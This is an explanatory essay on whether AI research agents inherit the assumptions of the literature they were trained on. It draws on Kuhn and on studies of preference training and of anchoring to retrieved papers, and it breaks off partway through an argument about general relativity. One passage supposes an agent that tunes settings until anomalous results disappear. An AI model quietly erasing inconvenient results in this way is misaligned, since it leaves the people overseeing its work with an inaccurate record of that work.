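# Do AI researchers trained on existing literature inherit its assumptions?

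## What is paradigm conservatism in an AI researcher?

Paradigm conservatism is the tendency to propose and pursue research that leaves a field's current framework in place. Historians and philosophers have long discussed it in human scientists. It is now relevant to AI too, because language models, the systems behind chatbots, propose research ideas, run experiments and write papers. They learned what research looks like from published work, written mostly by people who shared assumptions about which problems matter and how to approach them. The models may have picked up those assumptions along with the facts.

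Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, took a pessimistic view in his blog post "The Einstein AI Model". According to a commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly, Wolf argues that language models only recombine old ideas, and that recombination could not have produced Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy, Einstein's relativity or the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The commentator agrees that groundbreaking science needs more than recombination, but had begun to think that AI might manage it. The commentator also traces Wolf's argument to Thomas Kuhn, the American historian of science whose vocabulary this debate uses.

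### Normal science, anomaly and crisis

Kuhn (1962) argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that a mature field forms around a paradigm. He rejected the textbook picture in which science grows by adding one fact to another. He used the word "paradigm" in several senses, which Wray sets out for students in *Thomas Kuhn The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an admired piece of past work, such as Newton's *Principia*, that provides "model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners". The broad sense, which is more useful here, refers to the shared problems, methods, standards and background assumptions within which a field works.

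Most scientists spend their careers solving problems inside the paradigm without questioning it. Kuhn called this normal science, and also "mop-up work", though his examples include interesting problems. Henry Cavendish measured the strength of gravity a century after Newton had described it, and Euler, Lagrange and Laplace did some of their best mathematics on planets that pull on one another. Kuhn compared such problems to jigsaw puzzles, which have a guaranteed solution and rules about what counts as one. A child who rearranges the pieces into a prettier and more original picture has not solved the jigsaw. When a scientist fails to solve a problem, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory.

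An anomaly is a result that conflicts with what a paradigm leads scientists to expect. Scientists seldom treat one as a refutation. Newton's theory at first predicted only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to the Earth. A few people suggested changing the law of gravity, but almost nobody took them seriously. In 1750, after some sixty years, Alexis Clairaut showed that the error lay in the mathematics used to apply the law. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory. Astronomers set that discrepancy aside in much the same way, and it disappeared only when Einstein replaced the theory. It is hard to see how anyone working within Newtonian physics could have known beforehand that only Mercury's orbit required a new theory.

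If an important anomaly persists, a field may enter a crisis. Researchers patch the theory in incompatible ways, and the rules for research become less clear. Kuhn wrote that by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory (on which burning bodies give off a substance) as there were chemists studying gases. A crisis can end with scientists solving the problem within the old theory, shelving it for a later generation, or replacing the old paradigm with a new one. Kuhn called this last outcome a scientific revolution. Scientists do not give up a paradigm until they have another to replace it.

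A paradigm's assumptions may never have been written down. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier tested the "goodness" of a gas by shaking two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measuring what was left. Ordinary air left about one volume, and they were confident from past experience that any other gas would leave more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so both men identified it as a form of air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost nothing left. Kuhn commented that scientists who settle on an instrument and a routine for using it have already assumed, knowingly or not, that they will encounter only certain kinds of situation. A standard benchmark in machine learning can carry an assumption in the same way.

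Kuhn thought normal science was closer to a strength than a failing. *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves* (Nye, 2016) recounts a lecture he gave in 1959 at a conference on scientific talent, where most speakers praised open-minded "divergent thinking". Kuhn told them that science rests on "dogmatic initiation in a pre-established tradition" and that this training is part of why science produces anything new, because only someone who knows precisely what to expect can notice that something has gone wrong. A successful scientist therefore has to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast, and Kuhn called the strain between the two roles the essential tension.

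Expectation can also hide the anomaly altogether. Kuhn described an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed playing cards to people. A few of the cards were impossible, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people confidently named these trick cards as normal ones. Most people noticed the trick cards as the exposures grew longer. But even at forty times the exposure needed to recognize normal cards, people misnamed more than a tenth of the trick ones.

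Later scholars have qualified Kuhn's theory. Nye reports that historians who restudied Kuhn's revolutions, especially in chemistry, mostly found gradual change in which old practices continued alongside new ones, and that Kuhn likened revolutions to the branching of species in 1991. Wray (2024), in *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science*, observes that the argument for the essential tension assumed individuals working in isolated disciplines. That assumption fits a language model poorly, because the model's training text spans every discipline. Kuhn's terms still describe what a conservative researcher does, but they are a weaker guide to how often or how suddenly frameworks are replaced.

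### How developers build a language model and a research agent

Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and an enormous body of text, including web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. A procedure called gradient descent calculates which way to move each adjustable number to lower the penalty and shifts them all slightly. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Afterwards, if someone types "we trained the network with stochastic gradient", the model puts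 nearly all its probability on "descent", because that word comes next in so many papers.

A model's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible outputs before it receives feedback on the task. When a model is asked to suggest a research project, its prior already encodes assumptions about what research projects look like.

Post-training then turns this text predictor into a useful assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also collect judgements about which of two answers people prefer, and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. A further stage uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks that a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code many times, an automatic checker marks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Because no human needs to have written the solution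 first, this stage could in principle lead the model to approaches that the training text would not.

A research agent is a language model with tools and a procedure for searching literature, writing code and running experiments. In a typical cycle, it looks up related papers, proposes an idea, writes and runs a test of it, and uses the results to decide what to try next. Some agents also write a paper. Conservatism can enter at more than one point in this cycle. An agent might propose something bold but return to the standard method after a third failed run, in which case a study of its proposals alone would underestimate its conservatism.

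### Similar ideas, familiar ideas and inherited assumptions

People who call AI-generated research unoriginal often conflate three complaints. Homogeneity means that a model's ideas resemble each other. Proximity means that they stay close to the existing literature. Inheritance means that they depend on the literature's assumptions.

Suppose a lab asks a model for ten ideas for a better image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows. Most people in the field assume a classifier should be a neural network trained by gradient descent.

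The model might propose ten versions of one strange idea, a classifier made of chemical reactions that settle into different states for different pictures, with different reagents in each version. The batch would be very homogeneous, but nothing in the literature on classifiers looks much like it, and none of the versions uses a neural network.

Or the ten ideas might all differ, with each closely following a published paper by a dissenter. One might be to compare each new picture with stored examples, another to evolve small programs by mutation and selection, and so on through ten minority traditions. These ideas would be close to published work but not to one another, and they would not take the field's main assumption for granted. A model can produce such ideas because the literature it learned from includes dissent from the paradigm.

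In the remaining case, the ten ideas are varied and unlike anything published. One arranges a network's layers in the pattern of a folded paper crane, another orders the training images by the rules of a card game, and the other eight are just as odd. All ten still use a neural network trained by gradient descent, so the batch inherits the assumption completely, even though a reader would call it wildly creative.

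Researchers can estimate homogeneity by comparing a model's ideas with one another, as several studies have done, and proximity by comparing the ideas with published papers. Inheritance is harder to measure because someone first has to state the assumptions, and Kuhn warned that this may not be possible in full. He argued that scientists can agree on which achievements to imitate while disagreeing about the rules behind them, or never trying to state any. Evidence of one of these properties does not establish another. Low variety in a batch of ideas is a defect, but paradigm conservatism consists mainly of inheriting assumptions and habitually leaving them unchallenged.

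### A ladder of novelty

A system that fails at one degree of novelty may do well at another. The table sorts machine learning research by how much it changes the field's existing practice.

| Rung | What the work changes | Example from machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tuning a setting | A number or option inside a known method | Lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network |
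| 2. Recombining known methods | Which existing methods go together | Train a speech recogniser with a trick for varying the data that comes from image recognition |
| 3. A new method | The tools for a problem the field already recognises | Switch off random parts of a network during training so that it cannot lean on any one of them |
| 4. A new research question | What the field tries to find out | Ask why an invisible change to a photograph can make a classifier misname it |
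| 5. A new framework | The assumptions beneath the questions and methods | Replace neural networks trained by gradient descent with another way for machines to learn |

Work on the lowest three rungs is normal science in Kuhn's sense. The fourth rung lies between normal science and revolution. The question about altered photographs opened a large area of research without displacing neural networks, but other questions cannot be stated in the current paradigm's terms, and Kuhn observed that scientists tend to dismiss those as metaphysics or as someone else's concern. The top rung is revolution, though Nye's gradualist history suggests that a field can reach it by many smaller steps. Computer vision did something like this around 2012, when researchers largely stopped designing visual features by hand and let networks learn them, using a type of network that dated from the 1980s.

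*Creativity in Machine Learning*, a white paper from the van der Schaar Lab at Cambridge, uses a coarser scale from the philosopher Margaret Boden. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, exploratory creativity searches a space of possibilities whose rules stay fixed, and transformational creativity changes the rules. The white paper argues that AI models can combine and explore but, without further capabilities, struggle to revise the formulation of a problem. It attributes this to the objectives and optimisation methods used to train them. If that is right, models should have trouble from about the fourth rung of the ladder up.

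Height on the ladder is a poor measure of worth. Cavendish's measurement is on a low rung but is worth more than most proposals for a new physics. A researcher also can't always tell at the time which rung the work will end on. Priestley was doing low-rung work when he collected oxygen in a routine survey of the gases that solids give off. He identified it as nitrous oxide in 1774 and as an unusually pure sort of air in 1775. Lavoisier, who already suspected that the phlogiston theory was wrong, concluded by 1777 that it was a distinct gas and reached the highest rung by building a new chemistry on it.

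### Why the habits of AI researchers matter

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, including work on their own successors. If they lean towards the current framework, the next systems may be built within it even if a better one is available. The papers that AI researchers write also become training text for later models.

Newcomers give a human field some protection against paradigm conservatism. Kuhn noted that the people who invent new paradigms have almost always been very young or new to the field, though he admitted that this needed systematic study. Ten thousand copies of one model include no newcomers, since every copy has had the same training. But a model trained on every science is arguably something of an outsider in each.

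An AI researcher still needs some attachment to existing frameworks. In Kuhn's account, scientists notice anomalies because their commitment to a framework leads them to expect a different result. How an agent responds to an anomaly matters more. Suppose a training run produces a result that current theory cannot explain. The agent can report and investigate it, or it can adjust the settings until the result disappears, which is often sensible and is what a busy engineer would do. But an agent that always adjusted the settings, over thousands of runs a day, would erase the observations that Kuhn thought new frameworks start from.

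## Why would a language model inherit the assumptions of its training data?

Ordinary training and use push a research agent to stay inside its field's framework, even if nobody instructs it to. The agent learns to predict text, that text leaves out failures, raters reward familiar answers, and the agent reads recent papers before proposing an idea. Other features of language models work against this tendency.

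### Text prediction copies the field's habits

Suppose the papers on some problem use three methods, in shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the earlier text of a paper doesn't help predict which one it uses. A model that gives each method its true share has an average loss of 0.90 under the logarithmic loss used in training. The average is 1.10 for a model that treats the three as equally likely, and 1.02 for one that exaggerates the consensus to 78, 20 and 2 per cent. Gradient descent reduces this loss, so it moves the model towards the field's proportions.

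So text prediction alone reproduces a consensus without strengthening it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found signs of this copying in a finished assistant. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, its probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text.

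Unstated assumptions are a harder case, because the alternatives may make up almost none of the training text. People who train an image classifier by gradient descent seldom explain why they didn't use another method, so the text contains thousands of examples of the practice and very few passages that treat it as a choice. A model can predict such papers well without representing gradient descent as optional. It may still list the assumption if someone asks for it, but a prompt for ten research ideas doesn't include that request.

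*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained on publications learns the field's consensus as its prior, so it gives low probability to ideas that contradict that consensus. Its example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. Colleagues were hostile for years, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the finding. That is a guess, and most crystallographers of the time also dismissed it. A model's probabilities also depend on its prompt, so a detailed description of the pattern and of the checks against error could change them substantially. The prior matters most when the model has to choose what to look for, before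 there is a result to explain.

### Published papers leave out most failures

Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, collects figures on selective publication. Daniele Fanelli examined more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 and found that the share reporting positive results passed 80 per cent after 1999 and peaked at 88.6 per cent in 2005. Skill at choosing hypotheses is unlikely to explain such high rates, because Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 96 per cent of results were positive in ordinary psychology papers, compared with 44 per cent in registered reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Some of that difference may come from researchers using registered reports for riskier hypotheses. Many failures also never reach a journal. Annie Franco and colleagues found that researchers had not written up about two-thirds of the null results from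 a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation.

Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. In 93 per cent of them, the authors claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, but 79 per cent of those claims rested on a comparison with a weak version of the traditional method. A language model trained on these articles would learn that machine learning nearly always beats traditional methods.

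Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, quantifies the distortion as a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or that replicate. If psychologists present 92 per cent of their hypotheses as successful and 36 per cent replicate, the gap is 0.56. Chauhan's rough estimates are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan also argues that a research agent multiplies the distortion by 1.4 when it retrieves papers, 1.3 when it writes them up and 1.2 when it judges the result, or about 2.2 overall. But these multipliers are assumptions based on findings about related tasks, and nobody has measured them in a working agent.

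Ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a supply that runs down with use, illustrates the danger. An agent asked for ways to improve self-control would find the original claim, many follow-up experiments and approving reviews. If its search missed the large 2016 replication, which found little support for the effect, it could reasonably propose another study based on the theory.

Selective publication is a good reason to expect a model to be overconfident, but a weaker reason to expect it to favor the dominant paradigm. Most research takes place within that paradigm, so leaving out failures makes it look more successful than it is and hides anomalies that might have counted against it. But researchers who reject the paradigm publish their successes too, and an agent that doesn't know three groups tried an unorthodox approach and gave up without publishing may be more willing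 to try it.

The stronger influence may be what papers leave out about the research process. Authors rarely describe the weeks in which they doubted a hypothesis and dropped it, so the training data contains few examples of how to do that. Bisht and colleagues cite simulated discovery experiments by Ding and Li, in which language models extended known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have led them to abandon a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues attribute this to the training text, although the experiments as they describe them don't isolate that cause.

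Chemists have shown that failed experiments contain useful information for training models. Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on previously unpublished failed syntheses, and it was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. Alessandra Toniato and colleagues improved a language model's predictions of reactions by adding failed reactions to its training data. Both tasks required relatively little novelty, and neither result shows that including more failures in the training data would lead a model to produce ideas that challenge a theoretical framework.

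### Preference training favours the typical answer

Preference training often uses a second model that learns to predict people's choices. Developers adjust the language model to score well with this second model, but penalise it for moving too far from the base model, the text predictor they started with.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this procedure narrows a model's output even if every step works perfectly, because people like familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people prefer things they have met before and tend to believe statements that are easy to read. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in the ratings typicality bias. They model the reward for an answer y as

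reward(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

Here u(y) is how good the answer really is, p(y) is the probability the base model gives it, which stands in for familiarity, and α is the weight raters put on familiarity. Let β be the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model. Mathematicians already knew the best possible policy for this kind of problem. It multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Substituting the reward above turns the familiarity term into p(y) raised to the power α/β, so the new probability q(y) is proportional to

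p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving the base distribution raised to a power greater than one. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring the three methods' shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent and rescaling them to add up to 100 per cent gives about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. At a power of 3, the rarest method's share falls to about 0.4 per cent.

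The formula also shows how much better the rare method must be to become as likely as the common one. Raters with no typicality bias would have to value it about 1.8β more. At a power of 2, this difference doubles to about 3.6β, so an unconventional idea can still become the more likely output, but it needs a larger advantage.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation above its average than when it was one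 below. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This second test is weaker because it did not match answers on correctness and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset.

We can't use the 0.57 directly in the formula to calculate how much a real model has narrowed, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The direction of the bias is therefore well supported, but its size in a working assistant is not. The raters also judged general-purpose answers. Scientists rating research proposals might be more tolerant of strangeness, or they might be less tolerant because, as Bisht and colleagues point out, expert raters know the same literature the model learned from.

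Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five jokes with their probabilities. They argue that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is something like the spread the base model learned. They tested this on poems with Tulu 3, an open model family with saved copies from each stage of training. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between poems, computed from numerical representations of their meaning. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. After preference training, the model scored 10.8 per cent with ordinary prompting, which is 23.8 per cent of the base model's diversity. With the new prompt, it kept 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity.

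The model lost most of its diversity before preference training. Diversity under ordinary prompting had already fallen to 20.8 per cent after the supervised stage, in which the model imitates examples of good answers, so typicality bias in ratings can explain only the smaller drop that followed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that two models with the same sequence of stages lost diversity at different points. A third model, which went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning, typically kept more than 90 per cent of its diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied after supervised training than the text it was meant to match. Mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on a few typical answers, is therefore common but not inevitable.

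The remedy has limits too. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the remedy did about as well as asking for many answers at once, and sometimes worse. More importantly for paradigm conservatism, it is meant to restore the base model's spread of answers. It could bring the three methods back from 78, 20 and 2 per cent towards 60, 30 and 10, but it would not make the model any more likely to suggest a fourth method that the literature never mentions.

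### Retrieved papers anchor the next idea

Most research agents search the literature before they propose anything. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of that step in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*. They gathered 24,836 papers on 15 machine learning topics, all posted between January and July 2026. For each topic, they used each of five search strategies to pick ten sets of eight papers. One strategy favoured papers close to the topic, another favoured highly cited ones, and the rest used links such as shared citations. Each of ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) then wrote five ideas from the titles and abstracts in each set, plus 50 per topic with no papers, for a total of 45,000 ideas. The main comparison used four models released in 2025, whose training data was unlikely to include the papers.

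A language model's ideas stay close to the papers it is given. When Wang and colleagues had a model write ideas from the same eight papers, the ideas were 5.6 to 17.9 per cent less diverse than ideas written from no papers, depending on the search strategy used to find the papers. When they pooled ideas written from different sets of papers, the ideas were 10.2 to 18.1 per cent more diverse than with no papers for four of the five search strategies. The fifth strategy, which followed chains of citations, gave no gain, and its sets of papers were also the most alike.

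Wang and colleagues then looked for the papers that caused the anchoring. They removed one paper from the prompt and had the model process the same finished idea again. At each position in the text, they compared the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the paper, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The paper's score for a passage was the average divergence over that passage. They scored each idea's motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan separately.

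One or two of the eight papers had the top scores for all four parts in 79.3 per cent of ideas, and a single paper did in 39.5 per cent. Two ideas from the same set had the same top-scoring paper for a given part about 40 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent expected by chance. Groups of ideas that drew on more varied papers were more diverse, with a correlation of 0.70. *FlowPIE* (2026), which describes a system that searches the literature as it develops ideas, similarly reports that most of the system's ideas drew on about three publications.

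Some of this influence came from the order of the papers rather than their content. Even after Wang and colleagues shuffled the papers, the one listed first received between 21.7 and 34.5 per cent of the total score, depending on the model, compared with an equal share of 12.5 per cent. An agent's research direction may therefore depend partly on which abstract its search engine lists first.

The 2026 versions of the same four model families wrote more varied ideas without papers than the earlier versions had, and retrieval no longer increased diversity on average. Narrowing within a set still occurred in three commercial models, and in the 2026 models when they reasoned at length before answering.

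Wang and colleagues give good evidence of anchoring to particular papers, but they did not test whether retrieval ties a model to a paradigm. Their diversity measure compares the meaning of texts, so a batch of ideas could score well even if every idea in it involved training a neural network by gradient descent. All the papers came from seven months of one field and probably shared most of its assumptions. Nobody implemented the ideas, and the influence scores correlated only moderately (0.45) with human judgements of which papers mattered, though the human judges agreed with one another even less.

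Reading can also supply an idea that the model would have missed. In *Re-Search* (2026), models played a game in which they asked questions to identify the idea that solved a research problem. Some received a survey of possible approaches first. When the survey named the solution, every model reached it more often, and weak models benefited most. Without the name, models tended to ask about the right family of methods but had more trouble finding the specific idea. A literature search could help in the same way if the search engine ranks a neglected approach high enough for the agent to see it.

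### What pushes the other way

The training text contains dissenting as well as orthodox views, and it covers every discipline. An assumption that one field never states may be openly debated in another. Bisht and colleagues, who are otherwise pessimistic, accept that a model can connect two fields whose researchers don't read each other's work, much as Claude Shannon combined probability theory with electrical engineering to found information theory. But training merges all these traditions into a single distribution, which Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, consider one reason models produce similar ideas, so a user may need a specific prompt to reach the less common ones. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, reports that translating a prompt into several languages and combining the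 answers increases variety, apparently because each language brings different cultural habits. The gain may be smaller for science, because the great majority of accessible scientific publications are in English (*A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models*, 2025).

Unlikely ideas also keep some probability, so repeated sampling can find them. If a method has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in each answer, 22 independent attempts give a 90 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. After sharpening cuts its share to about 2 per cent, the same odds take 105 attempts, which still takes little compute. But squaring turns a chance of one in a million into roughly one in 460 billion in the same example, which is too rare for any lab to find by repeated sampling. Users can also ask for unlikely answers directly. Zhang and colleagues told models to give only answers with a probability below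 some threshold, and diversity rose as they lowered the threshold. They tested this in creative writing, where a strange answer does little harm, whereas in research someone still has to pick the one good strange idea out of many bad ones.

Finally, a model has no career to protect. Bisht and colleagues note that professional incentives steer scientists towards incremental projects rather than long, risky ones, and they think capable AI scientists could reduce this aversion to risk. A lab can assign an agent to an idea that would be too risky for a doctoral student. But whoever assigns the agent and pays for the computing may well face the same career incentives.

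## Does learning from past work rule out a new framework?

Text prediction, preference training and retrieval all make unorthodox ideas rarer. Several writers argue that a system trained on past work can't produce a new framework at all. Most of their arguments support only a weaker claim, either that a new framework would be hard to reach or that one kind of system won't reach it.

### Is anything strictly out of reach?

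*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) makes the boldest claim, that a language model can only interpolate "within the convex hull of the training corpus" and so cannot produce ideas that reject historical patterns. The convex hull of a set of points contains every point that a weighted average of them can produce. For example, the hull of temperatures ranging from 10 to 30 degrees includes 20 but not 40.

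But it isn't clear what the convex hull of a body of text would be, because nobody can average an astronomy textbook with a treatise on pendulums. A language model also assigns some probability to even very unlikely text, so it could produce a correct account of a theory nobody has thought of, though this is improbable.

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* adds that a model can't plan or backtrack within a single pass through its network, and concludes that any apparent reasoning repeats patterns from the training data. But a research agent makes many passes, so it can write down a step, test it and go back. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) point out that a model that adds tokens to its own context can in principle execute any algorithm.

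*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a more useful formal account. It sorts statements by how probable the training data makes them. Those with a probability near 1 are obvious. Discoveries lie in a middle region, where the data makes a statement more probable than noise but doesn't establish whether it is true. Some hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) lie there too, and the account offers no boundary that fully separates them from discoveries. If this is right, a model can't make discoveries without risking false statements, so it would need some way to check its guesses.

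### Reasoning in the terms of one's own age

Silver and Sutton's main argument is that an agent that learns by imitation takes over the methods of thought in its training data, and keeps the mistaken ones because it has no contact with the world that could expose the mistakes. They imagine training an agent on the thought of different periods. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem by spirits in things, a thousand years ago by God, and three hundred years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles, and Silver and Sutton say that an agent that can't do this becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

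They apply the same reasoning to rewards. If an expert scores a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the agent can't learn to propose experiments that the expert underrates. A score based on the measured result removes that limit. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker.

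As Silver and Sutton intend, the conclusion covers only agents cut off from the world, not those that run experiments and learn from them. "Trained on past text" is also an incomplete description of systems that have gone through long reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Most of these systems still start from human writing, and argument alone can't establish how much that confines them. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to do without human writing. Its investor Sequoia Capital writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company uses no human data at all.

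Experiments may not be enough either. Joseph Priestley, one of the best experimenters of the eighteenth century, defended phlogiston until he died.

### Siding with the consensus

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, imagine a language model trained on everything published up to 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo. They assume that the more often a claim appears in a model's training text, the more the model treats it as true. Most text contradicts a new framework when it first appears, so they conclude that the model would have called Galileo delusional. They think it would have been more likely to endorse Tycho Brahe's astrology, which was popular with the educated elite.

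The year 1633 is an awkward choice for their argument because the training text would have included Galileo's *Dialogue* (1632) and Kepler's planetary tables (1627), which were far more accurate than earlier ones. A model that could compare the tables with observations would have had a reason to favor the minority view. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, hold that models extrapolate from their training data in directions set by the context, so including Galileo's evidence in the prompt could also change the answer. A researcher can also test an idea without endorsing it.

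Felin and Holweg would disagree with that last reply. They think discovery depends on "data-belief asymmetry", a belief that goes beyond the evidence, or against it, and drives someone to produce new evidence. Their example is powered flight. In 1888, the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly and concluded that human flight was impossible. Wilbur Wright said he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes.

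But an agent can try an idea that it expects to fail. If an experiment costs $1,000 and success would be worth $100,000, a 2 per cent chance of success gives an expected return of $2,000. The Wrights' persistence is harder to reproduce. If a few crashes lower the agent's estimate to 0.5 per cent, the expected return falls to $500, which is less than the experiment costs, and the agent sensibly gives up.

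The Wrights also learned much from past work. They got records of earlier attempts from the Smithsonian Institution, studied the data of the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal, and found through their own measurements that some of his lift figures were too high. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case where the stubborn belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell such beliefs from delusions in advance. They also limit their claim to past and current AI, which in 2024 meant models with much less reinforcement learning than today's. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a model's assessment of a new framework, but it doesn't show that a model couldn't propose one.

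### Rewards for known answers

In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf argues partly from experience as a straight-A student who could predict exam questions but became, by Wolf's own account, a mediocre researcher. Developers test language models much like exam candidates, on questions with known answers, but a scientific revolution contradicts what people think they know. Wolf concludes that current methods produce models that resemble obedient students and at best fill in the gaps between known facts. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Wolf added that a great discovery is usually the most interesting output, not the most likely one.

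This argument concerns incentives, and Wolf says it holds if current trends continue. Some of its premises have already weakened. A proof checker rewards a correct proof whether or not the proof is new. Wolf also wrote in March 2025 that language models hadn't generated new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. That claim is now hard to maintain, because *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by Google's Co-Scientist system.

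Wolf expected some successes of this kind, including elegant new proofs, but doesn't count them as revolutions. He considers Move 37, the surprising move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, an excellent answer to a question set by the rules. Matching Einstein's achievement would mean inventing Go. Automatic checking helps less here, because somebody still has to choose the question, and no program can certify that it is worth asking. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicts long disputes over such cases, because researchers judge what is interesting partly by taste and fashion.

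*Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an essay by Djajadikerta from Asimov Press, warns that relying on such systems could lead to "hypernormal science", in which researchers keep getting better at prediction within current models but lose the capacity to ask new kinds of question. It gives the example of William Farr, who mapped deaths from London's 1849 cholera outbreak and found fewer on higher ground. He thought this was because bad air collected in low places, but the low districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. An AI trained on Farr's records could have forecast which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest, but it couldn't have arrived at a waterborne microbe as the cause, because nobody had recorded one. Similarly, an AI trained on centuries of breeders' records might predict offspring very well without ever discovering the gene.

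Both examples assume a system that sees only one set of records. John Snow published his theory that contaminated water spreads cholera in 1849, so a model that read widely would have come across it. Gregor Mendel did infer discrete units of inheritance from counts of offspring, though he bred his peas to get those counts. A system can't find what its data leaves out, but it may be able to read other sources or run a new experiment.

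Djajadikerta makes a stronger point about how an AI scientist selects its ideas. The easiest test to apply is whether an idea fits existing science, and a real change of framework would score badly on it. The essay also cites a study of 41 million papers, which found that research using AI covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower. People chose those topics, so the study is better evidence about AI as a tool than about the limits on what ideas a model can generate.

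### General relativity and the missing error

Zahavy (2026) makes the most detailed case in *LLMs can't jump*. Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, asks whether a modern AI with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity, the theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

The argument relies on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all the beans in a bag are white and these beans came from the bag, then these beans are white. Induction infers a rule from examples. If every bean drawn from the bag so far has been white, then they probably all are. Abduction guesses at something that would explain a surprising result. If there are white beans on the table, perhaps they came from the bag. The bag in this example is already known,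 but in a scientific revolution someone may also have to come up with the idea of the thing that explains the result.

Zahavy's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Induction couldn't have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory left almost no error to learn from.
2. Deduction couldn't have produced it either, because deduction draws consequences from axioms and Einstein needed new axioms.
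3. Einstein reached the new axioms by abduction, using an imagined physical experience.
4. Language models have no physical experience to use in this way.
5. Therefore they can't make Einstein's jump.

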